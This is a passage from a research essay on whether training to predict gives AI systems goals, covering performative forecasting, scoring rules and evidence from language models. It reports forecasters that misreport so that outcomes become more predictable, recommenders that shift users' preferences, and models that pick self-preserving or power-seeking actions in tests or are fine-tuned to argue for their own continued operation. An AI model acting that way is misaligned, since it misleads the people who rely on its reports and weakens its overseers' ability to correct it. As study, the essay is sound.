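A defender of the argument about drives could appeal to the free-energy principle instead of C. This is the broad claim behind active inference that any system which persists will look as though it is minimising free energy. If that were enough for having desires, a forecaster might have them. But Yon and colleagues note that the principle applies equally to a "brain, bacterium or birch tree", so it gives no more reason to credit a forecaster with desires than to credit a birch with them. Shah's utility function has a similar problem, because it fits a twitching robot as well as it fits anything else.

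Friston is cautious in his essay *The Physics of 'As If'*, saying that a brain behaves "as if" it were making inferences and that the mathematical equivalence behind this phrase allows several interpretations. He writes that astronomers can predict the moon's path exactly by treating it as a sphere, but anyone who wants to land there needs to know about the craters. Similarly, we can know that a system's behaviour fits the principle without knowing how its parts produce that behaviour.

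Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, say that some systems that minimise free energy, such as evolution and the weather, have no goals in the ordinary sense. They reserve human-like agency for systems that can model what would happen if they acted differently, so that "you and I can have 'goals', but the weather cannot". Like Kenton and colleagues' test, this criterion depends on how a system relates to the consequences of its actions. It is stricter than any criterion that follows from the free energy principle alone.

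Seth and colleagues call the principle a framework for generating hypotheses, not a hypothesis testable by itself. That is a reasonable way to do science, but Sun and Firestone reply that one can still ask which mental phenomena the framework explains. A principle that no behaviour could contradict can't show that every intelligent system has drives. In the more specific models built within it, whoever fills in C supplies the preferences.

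### Measuring agency in a maze

In *Active Inference*, Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) use a small simulated maze to distinguish zero, intermediate and high agency. The agent can go left, right or down to a cue. One side has cheese and the other has a shock, with even odds, and the cue shows which side has the cheese. Going left or right is final, because the agent then keeps observing whatever it found there. It has two moves but plans only one ahead, so it can't foresee that the cue will help it find the cheese. It visits the cue anyway, because that is the only first move with any information gain (one bit).

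Their measure of agency is empowerment, the greatest amount of information that an agent's choice of action can carry about its next observation:

Empowerment = max I(A; O)

A is the action, O is the next observation, I is the information they share in bits, and the maximum is over all ways of distributing probability among the actions. At the start, left and right give the same chances of each observation, so the agent has only two distinguishable options and an empowerment of log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If it goes left or right first, every later action leads to the same observation, so its empowerment is zero. After it visits the cue, its three actions lead to three different observations, so its empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits.

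Wilson and colleagues therefore get all three levels from one agent at different points in one maze. Empowerment measures how much control an agent has, whatever it wants. An agent with flat preferences, which would not care whether it got cheese or a shock, would also visit the cue to gain one bit of information, and would then have the same 1.585 bits of empowerment. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that preferences can even count against an agent. If empowerment covered only the actions an agent would choose, an agent that prefers cheese would always have zero empowerment, because it always goes to the cue and then to the cheese.

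A forecaster can also have control without wanting anything. If the program's forecast of "danger" always starts a bank run and its forecast of "safe" always prevents one, it has one bit of empowerment over depositors, even if it bases its forecasts only on the bank's accounts. Wilson and colleagues conclude that regulators should control low-agency systems from outside and high-agency systems increasingly through their preferences. The maze example gives little support for this, because the same agent would change category within a single step.

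### Language models and the missing loop

Language models also predict, and *Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) describes them as unusual active inference systems. The paper compares training to perception, because the model receives text and adjusts to reduce its errors. It also counts the model's outputs as actions. People publish these outputs on web pages, carry out plans they suggest, pass them to other software and pick up ideas from them. Some of the results end up in the text that developers use to train later models.

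What Kulveit and colleagues find missing is a quick route from these actions back to perception. They wrote that developers trained a new generation only about once a year, and that most effects of a model's outputs never reached the next one. They describe three ways in which the loop could close, from loosest to tightest:

1. Model outputs spread across the internet, and developers don't filter them out of the next model's training text.
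2. Developers use conversations with a model to train later versions of it.
3. A model learns continuously from its own outputs and users' responses.

They expect a tighter feedback loop to make models more aware of themselves. Someone watching dozens of security-camera feeds could find themselves on the screens by waving a hand, and a model might similarly learn about itself by seeing what its outputs do. They also think models would learn to change the world to fit their own predictions, even if no developer intended this.

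The prediction about self-awareness seems more secure than the one about a drive. In active inference, an agent both revises its beliefs and chooses its actions to reduce prediction error. Neither pretraining nor the code that samples a language model's words compares possible outputs by how predictable they would make the world. Closing the loop would put the effects of outputs into the training text but would not add that comparison. The model might still learn to make it if training somehow favoured weights whose outputs made later text easier to predict. Kulveit and colleagues derive their prediction from the theory and report no experiment on whether this happens.

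The live forecaster, which is retrained monthly, is an example of their second route. If a forecast of 60% frightens depositors into a run, the run enters the records, and the program learns to predict more runs at similar banks. So far it has only changed its model to fit the world, although its own forecast helped cause the run.

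## Predictions that change what they predict

Like the live forecaster, many programs in real use change what they predict. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes some medical cases. A forecast can help cause the outcome it predicts. If a program gives a patient a very high chance of dying, for example, doctors may stop life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies. A forecast can also help prevent the outcome, as when a program warns that a patient will probably be back in hospital soon, so the hospital arranges extra care and the patient stays at home.

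Forecasts that influence what they predict give the strongest support for the step from preferring outputs to preferring states of the world. A forecast of a riot can help start one and so make itself correct, whereas the riot that the judge dreads does nothing to make the verdict correct.

### Scores that reward honesty

A scoring rule is a formula that gives a forecaster a number of points, depending on the forecast and on what then happened. Under the quadratic score, someone who gives a bank run a probability of p receives

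2 × (the probability given to what happened) − p² − (1 − p)²

If the real chance of a run is q, the average score works out as

q² + (1 − q)² − 2(p − q)²

The last term penalizes missing the real chance, and the rest doesn't contain p, so the forecaster does best by reporting p = q. A scoring rule is strictly proper if an honest report always has a higher average score than any other. The logarithmic loss used to train forecasters and language models also has this property, once we reverse its sign to turn it into a score.

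All this assumes that the forecast does not change q. If it can, the terms q² + (1 − q)² matter too. Their sum is 0.5 when a run is as likely as not and rises to 1 as a run becomes certain or impossible. A forecaster can therefore gain by making the outcome more predictable, pushing q toward 0 or 1, whichever is easier.

### Giving up accuracy for predictability

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose a forecast of p makes the chance of a run

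f(p) = 0.3 + 0.2(p − 0.3)

so that every extra percentage point in the forecast adds a fifth of a point to the real chance. If the program reports 30%, the chance is 30%. A forecast that is correct once we count its own influence is called a fixed point, and 30% is the only one here. But it doesn't earn the highest score:

| Report | Resulting chance of a run | Points for predictability | Penalty for inaccuracy | Average score |
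|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.580 | 0 | 0.580 |
| 0.233 | 0.287 | 0.591 | 0.006 | 0.585 |

The score-maximising report is about 0.233. It understates the risk of a run by more than five percentage points, but it makes a run slightly less likely and the outcome slightly easier to predict.

To see why a lie pays, consider how fast the average score changes as p increases:

4(f(p) − p) + f′(p)(4p − 2)

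Here f′(p) is the slope of f, which is 0.2 throughout. The first term favours reports closer to the truth, and the second comes from the report's effect on the truth. At the honest report of 0.3, the first term is zero and the second is −0.16, so lowering the report slightly raises the score. Near the honest report, the penalty for a small misreport is tiny because it depends on the square of the error, whereas the gain from changing the truth is proportional to the error.

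The live forecaster would instead settle at 30%. If its first figure for banks of this kind were 50%, the next month's records would show runs at 34% of them, so after retraining it would report 34%. Its next figures would be 30.8% and 30.2%. Retraining takes the recorded outcomes as given, so only the first term applies. The forecaster would not move to 23.3%, which would score better, because nobody would have compared the scores that different figures would earn.

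### Optimal and stable models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, introduced a general framework for such cases. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results when people use a model with weights θ. The model's performative risk is its average loss on data from D(θ). There are then two different ways in which a model can be the best:

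- A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all models, each judged on the data that it would itself produce.
- A performatively stable model has the lowest loss of all models on the data that *it* produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged.

In the invented example, the first corresponds to reporting 23.3% and the second to reporting 30%. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. With suitable numbers, the stable model correctly gives heads a 72.2% chance, while the optimal model gives it 75% when the real chance is 72.5%. When the chance of heads is above 50%, this kind of influence leads the optimal model to overstate it.

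They also prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the loss is well behaved and the data don't change too much when the model changes. Under similar conditions, stable and optimal models are close together. When the conditions fail, retraining may never converge.

Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, say that the optimal model is typically more desirable because it has the lowest loss. This makes sense for a firm that only cares about its losses, but someone who relies on the forecasts would rather have the true figure. The survey also explains that optimal models are harder to find than stable ones, because we can check that a model is stable using only the data it produces, but to check that it is optimal we have to know how the world would have reacted to every other model. Someone who thinks a trained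 forecaster will steer the world therefore has to explain where it learned about those reactions.

### A bank with three correct forecasts

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give an example in which a newspaper's AI forecasts a bank run and its readers react strongly. The chance of a run is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

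which has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. Each of these forecasts would be correct if the newspaper printed it.

Suppose the live forecaster makes forecasts for many such banks and its engineers retrain it every month. If its first forecast is 59%, slightly fewer than 59% of the banks suffer runs. The next forecast is lower, and the forecasts gradually fall to 10%. If it starts at 61%, they climb to 90%. It stays at 60% only if it starts exactly there, because f has a slope of about 1.2 near that point, so each retraining makes any deviation larger.

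A difference of two percentage points in the first forecast decides whether most of these banks survive. Something has selected one future over another, but the retraining never compared them, and the program would have moved towards the other just as easily. The first figure may have come from old records that happened to include a bad year. This is similar to the shopper taking the left-hand tin because it catches the light, but the consequences are far more serious.

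By contrast, a forecaster that maximised its quadratic score would, under the same formula, report 100% whatever the earlier forecasts had been. The chance of a run would then be 94.6%, and the average score 0.892, compared with 0.820 for an honest forecast of 10% or 90%. (Under the logarithmic score it would report slightly less than 100%, because a certain forecast that fails loses infinitely many points.) By any reasonable definition, this system has a goal that concerns the world, since it would select the panic because a panic is easy to predict, and would switch to a low figure if depositors became easier to keep calm than to frighten.

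A forecaster can also take its influence into account without having such a goal. It can look for a number p with f(p) = p, a condition that mentions the effects of the answer but doesn't rank them. Three numbers meet this condition, so something else has to select one. Bengio and colleagues would have the ordinary code around the predictor choose between these fixed points by explicit criteria that people have audited. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes answering with a set of probabilities instead of a single one. One version treats all self-fulfilling values even-handedly, and the set shrinks to the usual single figure when the forecast has no influence. This removes the arbitrary choice, but for a bank like this one, a set that covers both 10% and 90% would give depositors little information.

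The forecaster's record also wouldn't reveal that it had influenced anything. If its forecasts have settled at 90%, about nine in ten of the banks do suffer runs, so it looks like an accurate observer of a fragile banking system. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows more generally that a predictor can shape the data and still make predictions that are computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes. To detect the influence, someone has to change the forecasts and see whether the outcomes change, which is the approach of *Actions Have Consequences* (2026).

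### How common and how large the distortion is

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper scoring rule avoids the problem. For any such rule and any probability strictly between 0% and 100%, they can construct a world in which that probability is the only fixed point but some other report scores higher. The world can even be one that dampens the influence of forecasts, as in the invented example. They also consider worlds drawn at random from a broad family of smooth functions f, where with probability 1 no fixed point strictly between 0% and 100% maximises the score. An honest report could be the best there only if the second term in the rate of change were exactly zero, as it is at 50% under the quadratic score.

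The theorems also limit the size of the distortion. For the quadratic score, the error of a score-maximising report is at most the greatest slope of f times the report's distance from even odds. A forecaster whose report has little influence on the outcome therefore has little incentive to misreport. In the invented example, the limit is 0.2 × (0.5 − 0.233) = 0.053, which equals the error in the table.

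Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts over five outcomes to measure the typical size of the errors. They generated 1,000 random worlds in which the real probabilities were a linear function of the forecast, and dropped 52 because the computation took longer than two minutes. In the other 948, the distance between the score-maximising report and the resulting probabilities averaged 0.100, which is like moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. The reports were further from the fixed point, by 0.152 on average, because they had also changed the real probabilities. The errors tended to be larger where forecasts had more influence, and larger still where the fixed point was far from even odds.

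These worlds were randomly generated, so the averages are weak evidence about real banks or elections. They do show that the distortion also occurs outside carefully chosen counterexamples. However, they apply to forecasters that already maximise their score, taking their own influence into account, and don't show that training produces such forecasters.

For two outcomes, a specially designed scoring rule can make the distortion as small as we like if we know a limit on the slope of f. But the rule then rewards accuracy very unevenly. For a slope of up to 1 and an error of at most 0.01, the paper's formula makes accuracy near a probability of two thirds about 130,000 times as important as accuracy near one half, so a program trained with such a rule might forecast evenly balanced events very badly. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule that keeps the error this small has the same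 defect. If there are several fixed points, the rule still favours either the highest or the lowest.

With three or more outcomes, even this is impossible. No proper scoring rule can guarantee an error below a certain size, which depends on how strongly the world can react. The proof uses a kind of false report that two outcomes don't allow. With two outcomes, a forecaster can only raise or lower one probability, but with three it can also move between different forecasts that would earn the same expected score if they were true. A small move of this kind barely lowers the expected score. The proof constructs a world that becomes more predictable the further the report moves in this way, so the forecaster gains more from the false report than it loses.

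### Changing how the forecaster is paid

One response is to punish lies directly. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds a fine for misreports caught by an audit, which is more likely to catch larger ones. Under a strictly proper score, no fine is large enough to make honesty the best policy unless the true chance is 0, 50% or 100%. For a very small lie, the expected fine and the penalty for inaccuracy are both close to zero, so some lie still leaves the predictor better off than honesty. Higher fines do make the best lie smaller. With the earlier invented numbers, an expected fine of five times the squared misreport (on Chan's scale) would raise the best report from 23.3% to 29.3%.

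Chan's solution is to pay the forecaster a fixed amount, whatever happens, and still impose the fine. The forecaster then gains nothing by changing the world and does best by avoiding the fine. But the auditor must be able to tell how far a report is from the truth, and an auditor who can do that reliably has less need of a forecaster. Chan also says it is unclear how to impose such a fine on an AI system.

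Another approach is to predict what will happen under each possible decision. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) discusses a forecast of Covid-19 cases. If the forecast is high, the government imposes social distancing and there are few cases. If it is low, the government does nothing and there are many. No single forecast can be right, but the forecaster can correctly say that there will be few cases with distancing and many without it. The forecast affects the number of cases only through the government's decision, so it doesn't change how many there will be under a given decision. Reports on climate change use the same method when they give a temperature for each scenario of future pollution.

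Conditional forecasts guarantee that a correct answer exists, but the forecaster may still gain by giving a wrong one. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010), which we can apply to a regulator with two plans for rescuing a bank. Plan A would work with a probability of 50% and plan B with a probability of 25%. The regulator will choose whichever plan has the better forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the regulator chooses A, whose outcome is as hard to predict as possible because it has an even chance of working. If the forecaster is honest about B but says that A has only a 20% chance, the regulator chooses B, and the false forecast for A is never tested. Because B's outcome is easier to predict, the forecaster's average squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.19.

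Boeken and colleagues prove that we can't in general rely on the forecast for the chosen option being correct, as it was for plan B. Their theorem covers ordinary scoring rules, which use only the forecast for the option taken and the outcome. If we know nothing about how people choose between options in response to forecasts, no such rule guarantees that the best-scoring forecast is correct, even for the option they take. (The exceptions are trivial rules, such as giving everyone the same score.) The proof uses a case where people choose the less predictable option whenever the forecasts are correct or nearly so. A forecaster can then get them to choose the more predictable option only by misreporting.

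They propose two solutions. The first is to pay the forecaster according to how well the decision turns out for the decision-maker, plus a small bonus for accuracy. This works if the decision-maker chooses the option that looks best given the forecasts, and if the bonus is too small to make the forecaster favor a worse option. But it gives the forecaster a stake in the outcome, which people who want a disinterested predictor hope to avoid. Someone also has to define a good outcome.

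The second way is to remove the points for predictability. The average squared error of a forecast p is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where q is the real chance. The second part measures how unpredictable the event is, so we can estimate it from the outcomes and subtract it. If runs occur at a proportion r of n similar banks that received the same forecast, the corrected error is

(p − r)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1)

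On average this equals (p − q)², so the forecaster no longer gains by making the world predictable. The method needs at least two comparable cases for every option that people take, which are easy to find for loans but hard to find for a unique event such as a war. It also doesn't distinguish between several fixed points. In the bank with three correct forecasts, all three have a corrected error of zero.

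*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) makes forecasters compete by giving each one its own score minus the average score of the others. If one of them steers the regulator towards the more predictable plan B, the others find B easier to predict too, and the advantage cancels out. A forecaster can get ahead only by being more accurate than its rivals about whichever plan the regulator picks. Hudson proves that if the regulator goes by the most favourable forecast for each plan, then in every equilibrium (where no forecaster can gain by changing only its own report) the regulator picks the best plan and all the forecasts for it are honest. Among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones have this property, so Hudson thinks incentives for honesty are very unlikely to arise by accident.

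Hudson also trained small neural networks in an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training deliberately included the incentive to steer, because the gradient accounted for each forecast's effect on the choice of action. With an ordinary score, the networks got better at predicting the outcome of whichever action the user took, but their forecasts across all the actions improved early and then got worse, and the user's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scores, both kinds of accuracy continued to rise and the user did better. The proofs assume that all forecasters know the true probabilities, so the method is less certain to work when rival forecasters know different things.

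### When learners exploit their influence

The incentive to steer exists whenever a forecast can make the world more predictable, but a learner won't necessarily respond to it. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested when learners respond. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a program causes in its own future data. An incentive to cause it is *present* if doing so would improve performance, and *hidden* if the learner wouldn't learn to do it even with unlimited ability and training.

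In the first test, a program repeatedly guesses two random numbers that each average zero, so the best guess for both is zero. But if the program guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes easy to predict. Programs trained by ordinary gradient descent guessed close to zero, so they did not act on the incentive to make the other number predictable.

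Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, in which many copies learn in parallel. At regular intervals, the procedure replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and slightly alters settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the programs often learned to make the bad guess. The loss was the same, and gradient descent still did not account for the future. But a copy that happened to make its own future easier scored well when the procedure compared the copies, so the procedure kept it.

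The second test was a version of the prisoner's dilemma that a program plays against its own past self. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the score in the next round by a full point. The program was supposed to consider only the current round, so it should always have defected. Programs trained the ordinary way passed this test too, and programs trained with population-based training often failed it.

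Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, sometimes failed even without any population. In three of five runs, the program went on cooperating about 80–90% of the time. A program that cooperates now has usually also cooperated in the previous round, so cooperation tends to coincide with high rewards, and Q-learning attributed those rewards to cooperation. A learner can therefore come to influence its future data without planning ahead, by treating a correlation as an effect.

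To fix this, Krueger and colleagues moved the learners between separate copies of the environment, so that when one learner made the future easier, another got the benefit. This reduced the bad behaviour in both tests almost to the level of ordinary training, although with small populations and very frequent selection the programs still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

The remedy didn't work in a more realistic simulation of a news service, where showing users an article made them more interested in its topic and users who disliked what they saw tended to leave. Population-based training made the program more accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further, and usually left an audience of a single type of user. Only among programs that were more than 60% accurate did it cause more change than ordinary training. This gives some support to the idea that skill makes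 steering more likely, though only for programs whose training already selected for the results of steering. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, expect the same problem in systems trained directly for long-term results, because these systems have an incentive to make users' preferences easier to satisfy.

These experiments suggest that selecting among versions by their track records could turn the live forecaster into one that steers, while monthly retraining by gradient descent isn't enough. Suppose the engineers trained twenty versions, let each advise a different town for a year, and kept the one with the best record. A version that tended to exaggerate and so made its town more predictable would have an advantage, although no engineer intended this and the version might contain no representation of depositors.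 Competition between companies could have the same effect if customers preferred the forecaster with the best record.

Hudson mentions that forecasters might come to exploit their influence through competition of this kind, or through development by methods other than gradient descent. A third way is for a model to search through possible forecasts for the one with the highest expected score. The model would then be comparing the forecasts itself, so nobody outside would have to select it for its effects.

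Language models face similar feedback when they learn from text that earlier models wrote. According to *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias* (2026), this can strengthen biases or make a model's outputs worse. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) applies the idea of a stable model to language models that help produce their own training data. Such loops resemble the bank with three correct forecasts. They can change a model a great deal, but they needn't teach it to prefer one outcome to another unless something also selects for the results.

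Hudson's list also includes models that, like the archive forecaster, learn only from historical data. Such a model might begin to steer once it is in use and knows that it has influence, since its training would have neither rewarded nor penalised steering. Hudson's second experiment gives some reason to doubt that this would happen by default. When networks that had already learned to steer continued training without the gradient through their influence, they steered less. But these networks were tiny and had learned nothing about the world outside their eight actions, whereas a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about people who say things to influence others.

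## Goal-directed behaviour in models trained to predict text

Language models learn from text, much of it written by people who wanted something. A model that predicts sales pitches, ransom notes and the moves of chess champions will produce text that seems goal-directed. This doesn't settle whether learning to predict gives a model any goals of its own. The best evidence on that question comes from pretrained models, which have only learned to predict text, but many well-known experiments used chat assistants, which have had further training.

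A goal can appear in a model's output because the model is predicting a character who has it. A model may also prepare for words that come later in a text, which looks like planning. Neither is a stable preference of the model's own. Such a preference should affect the output whoever is speaking, whereas a character's preference should disappear when the text turns to someone else. The model's own preference should also shift its probabilities away from the evidence and towards whatever it prefers.

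### Predicting characters who have goals

In the 2022 essay "Simulators", the pseudonymous writer janus compared a pretrained model to the laws of physics. The laws determine how a person walks across a room but have no goal themselves. Similarly, the model determines how a text continues, and the text may contain characters with plans. janus called the model a simulator and the characters simulacra.

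Jacob Andreas explained in "Language Models as Agent Models" (2022) why training might produce this. The training text has a huge number of authors with different beliefs and aims, and it mostly lacks labels that would identify them. A model predicts the next word better if it infers from the words so far what the author believes and is trying to do. We can write this as

p(next word | text) = Σ p(c | text) · p(next word | text, c)

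where c runs over the characters who might be speaking. Suppose a shopkeeper is replying to a complaint, and the letter so far suggests a 90% chance that he is honest and a 10% chance that he is a crook. If an honest shopkeeper would offer a refund 80% of the time and a crook 10% of the time, the model should give a refund a probability of 73%. Then the letter mentions that he hid the same fault from an earlier customer, which a crook is twenty times as likely to write. The chance that he is a crook rises to 69%, and the probability of a refund falls to 32%. The model now predicts a more selfish act, but the formula has no term for what the model would like the shopkeeper to do.

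Murray Shanahan and colleagues illustrated the idea with a game of twenty questions in "Role Play with Large Language Models" (2023). A chat assistant says it has thought of an object and answers questions about it. If the user asks what the object was and then regenerates the reply, the assistant may name a different object that also fits the earlier answers. Unlike a person playing the game, the model never settled on one object, because several characters with different objects in mind could have given those answers. Shanahan and colleagues didn't find this entirely reassuring, since a system that plays a character fighting for its life could do as much harm as one that really wanted to live.

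*FAQ*, an online essay on "goal agnosticism", applies the distinction to chess. If the text suggests a very strong player, a good predictor continues it with very strong moves. The simulated player behaves as if it cared about the board, but the predictor does not care about it. One could test this by giving the same model the record of a game between beginners. A model that wanted to win would start playing well, while a predictor would keep making beginners' mistakes.

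The essay defines a goal-agnostic system as one without "unconditional preferences about external world states", whose utility function covers only how it maps inputs to outputs. The first part means that someone can get a predictor to simulate a dangerous character, but the predictor doesn't steer towards dangerous outcomes by default. The second part adds little, because Rohin Shah's construction gives every system a utility function of that kind.

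Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, extend the simulator view to chat assistants. They think that a model learns a large repertoire of characters in pretraining, and that further training mostly refines one of them, the helpful "Assistant" that users talk to. This would explain some odd results from models trained further. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code in answer to simple requests, for example, it also began to express a wish to harm people. Someone who secretly puts security holes in other people's programs is more likely to be malicious, so the training made a malicious Assistant more probable, just as the hidden fault made a crooked shopkeeper more probable. The effect went away when the requests explicitly asked for insecure code. (A commenter in *the persona selection model*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, prefers to speak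 of circuits that can simulate any author and other circuits that select the author's traits. The commenter calls the difference very small.)

Marks and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4, another model with further training, the beginning of a private thought about not revealing its secret goal. The model completed the thought with "making paperclips", a stock example in writing about dangerous AI. The researchers find it extremely implausible that any of Claude's later training encouraged this goal. The model probably selected a secret goal that suited an AI character.

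It is uncertain whether finished assistants have goals outside their characters. On one view, the model is an alien creature with its own goals that wears the Assistant as a mask. On the opposite view, the model is like an operating system on which the Assistant runs, and only the Assistant has goals. A third view, between these, is that the model learns a simple rule for switching characters. If a company rewarded it for keeping users engaged, it might change character whenever a user seemed bored. The system as a whole would then behave as if it wanted to hold the user's attention, even if no character wanted to. That goal would be the system's own, though it would come from the reward and not from prediction.

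Some evidence counts against the first view. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6, which had also been trained further, the prompt "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual conversation formatting. The model continued the text as if it came from a programmer's notebook file, without writing a poem. A system with goals of its own would have little reason to drop them when the formatting changed, although a single continuation can't rule out goals that appear only in rare situations.

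### Statements about self-preservation

Ethan Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that pretrained models already gave answers expressing a wish for self-preservation. In "Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations", they used language models to write large sets of test questions, including some about whether an AI would accept being shut down. Larger models more often gave answers expressing a desire to keep their goals and acquire resources. Pretrained models usually showed the same tendencies as models trained further on human feedback, but less strongly.

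The questions were part of a conversation with an AI assistant, so a pretrained model answered them by predicting what such an assistant would say. Stories about computers that resist being switched off go back at least to HAL 9000 in the film *2001*. The simulator view therefore predicts these answers, and the answers don't show that the predictor itself would try to survive.

If the stories are responsible, changing them should change the answers. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by pretraining four versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights, each on roughly 550 billion words and word fragments. One version learned from ordinary web text. For the second, they removed about 9% of the text by cutting documents that mentioned AI or mentioned other intelligent non-humans negatively. For the other two, they kept the ordinary text and added synthetic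 documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions. The AI systems acted badly in the documents for one version and well in those for the other. The documents imitated news articles, research papers, science fiction and other genres.

The test had 4,174 questions. Each put an AI assistant in a situation with one acceptable action and one harmful action that would help with many goals, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. In one question, the AI is designing its own successor and can secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in about two thirds of the questions, and none were written for the rest. The pretrained models chose the harmful action at these rates:

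| Text about AI in pretraining | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A program that chose at random would take the harmful action half the time, so 45% isn't a sign of a strong wish for power, and 51% may show little more than indecision. The low figures are more informative. Changing 1% of the text cut harmful choices by four fifths, and the drop was just as sharp on questions for which the model had seen no matching documents. If learning to predict had given the model a drive for self-preservation, we would expect the drive to survive such a small change.

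Tice and colleagues describe their questions as measuring how the model predicts that an "AI assistant" will behave, so the results are about a character. They can't exclude a goal in the predictor that doesn't affect these answers. The harmful choices that remained after the filtering might reflect a goal of the predictor's own, but they could also come from the remaining text, which was still full of people who cling to life and power. Researchers could test this by giving the same dilemmas to other characters, such as a tyrant facing a revolt and a monk who has renounced the world. A model that only predicts characters should have the tyrant hold on to power and the monk give it up, while a model with its own bias towards survival should make the monk cling to life more than the text warrants.

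The evidence that stories about bad AI make models worse is weaker than the evidence that stories about good AI make them better. Adding bad examples made no difference on the questions without matching documents. After Tice and colleagues trained all four versions further on conversations and human preferences, the version with the bad examples chose harmful actions less often than the version trained on ordinary text. The good examples still helped at this stage. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version trained on them chose harmful actions 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the version trained on ordinary text. Each version had only one training run, and the questions offered just two options, so small differences are weak evidence.

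Descriptions of a behaviour can change how a model acts even when it has seen no examples. Marks and colleagues mention an experiment in which researchers trained a model further on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When later told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German. Documents that describe how AI systems behave could affect the Assistant in the same way.

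Developers can also easily train a model directly to defend its own existence. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, further trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on answers that explained why its continued operation mattered, then tested it in 36 new situations. In one, it played a university help desk during a change of accounts, and the user repeatedly asked only for a short incident note. The model recommended keeping itself available and cited the experience it had built up. Because this behaviour came from training on examples, it is not evidence that prediction produces self-preservation, but it does show why similar statements by a finished assistant reveal so little about their origin.

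### Preparing for later words

A language model can reuse the activations it computes at one word when it processes every later word. Suppose a text begins "12 × 7, as everyone in the class knew, is". While processing the 7, the model could already work out 84, which doesn't help it predict the comma that comes next but could help it predict what follows "is". This resembles planning, which might seem to require a goal, since plans are normally made to achieve something.

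Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, explain how ordinary training can teach a model to do this. The loss for a passage is the sum of the losses at its individual words. Let L(j) be the loss at word j, and let θ(i) be the weights as the model uses them at word i. Training follows the gradient

Σ ∂L(j)/∂θ(i)

where the sum runs over all pairs of words with j ≥ i. The terms with j = i improve the prediction made at each word. The terms with j > i change the computation at an earlier word in order to improve a later prediction.

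This training rewards the model for preparing to predict later words but not for trying to influence them, because it can't change the later words in its training text, just as the archive forecaster can't change past bank runs.

Wu and colleagues considered two explanations for why a model's activations contain information about later words. Under *pre-caching*, the model computes something because it will be useful later, as with the 84. Under *breadcrumbs*, the model computes only what helps it predict the next word, and this happens to be useful later too. To distinguish between them, they trained "myopic" models by blocking the terms with j > i. These models can still use what they computed earlier, but they never learn to compute anything to help predict later words.

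The first experiment used an artificial task with a random number at each position. The correct output was sometimes that number and sometimes a sum of sines calculated from the previous ten numbers. A small model does best if it calculates each sine as the number arrives, in case it needs the result later. When the sum was the correct output 30% of the time, ordinary training reached a scaled error of 0.003, compared with 1.03 for myopic training and 1.26 for always answering zero. So a model trained only to predict can learn to pre-cache when the task requires it.

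Pre-caching mattered much less for ordinary language. A version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, trained only on prediction, reached a loss of 3.28, compared with 3.40 for its myopic counterpart, so myopic training lowered the typical probability of the correct word by about 11%. A model that could use nothing it had computed at earlier words had a loss of 5.33, so breadcrumbs explain most of the benefit of using earlier computation. Pre-caching mattered more in larger models, up to the largest that Wu and colleagues tested, which had 2.8 billion weights.

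Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, add a third explanation. A model uses the same weights at every word, so a computation it learns because it is useful at one word will also occur at words where it has no use. They also found a larger benefit from pre-caching than Wu and colleagues did. For tiny models trained on children's stories, blocking it raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29, which cuts the typical probability of the correct word by more than half, but didn't harm simple grammar. In the pretrained model Gemma 2, however, the features that mainly affected later predictions contributed less to forecasts of upcoming words than the features that mainly affected the next word, which again favours the breadcrumbs explanation.

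How far ahead a model's information reaches seems to depend heavily on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that small models trained only to predict text held a good deal of information about later steps when they had to find a path, but mainly held information about the next few words on artificial grammars.

### Planned rhymes

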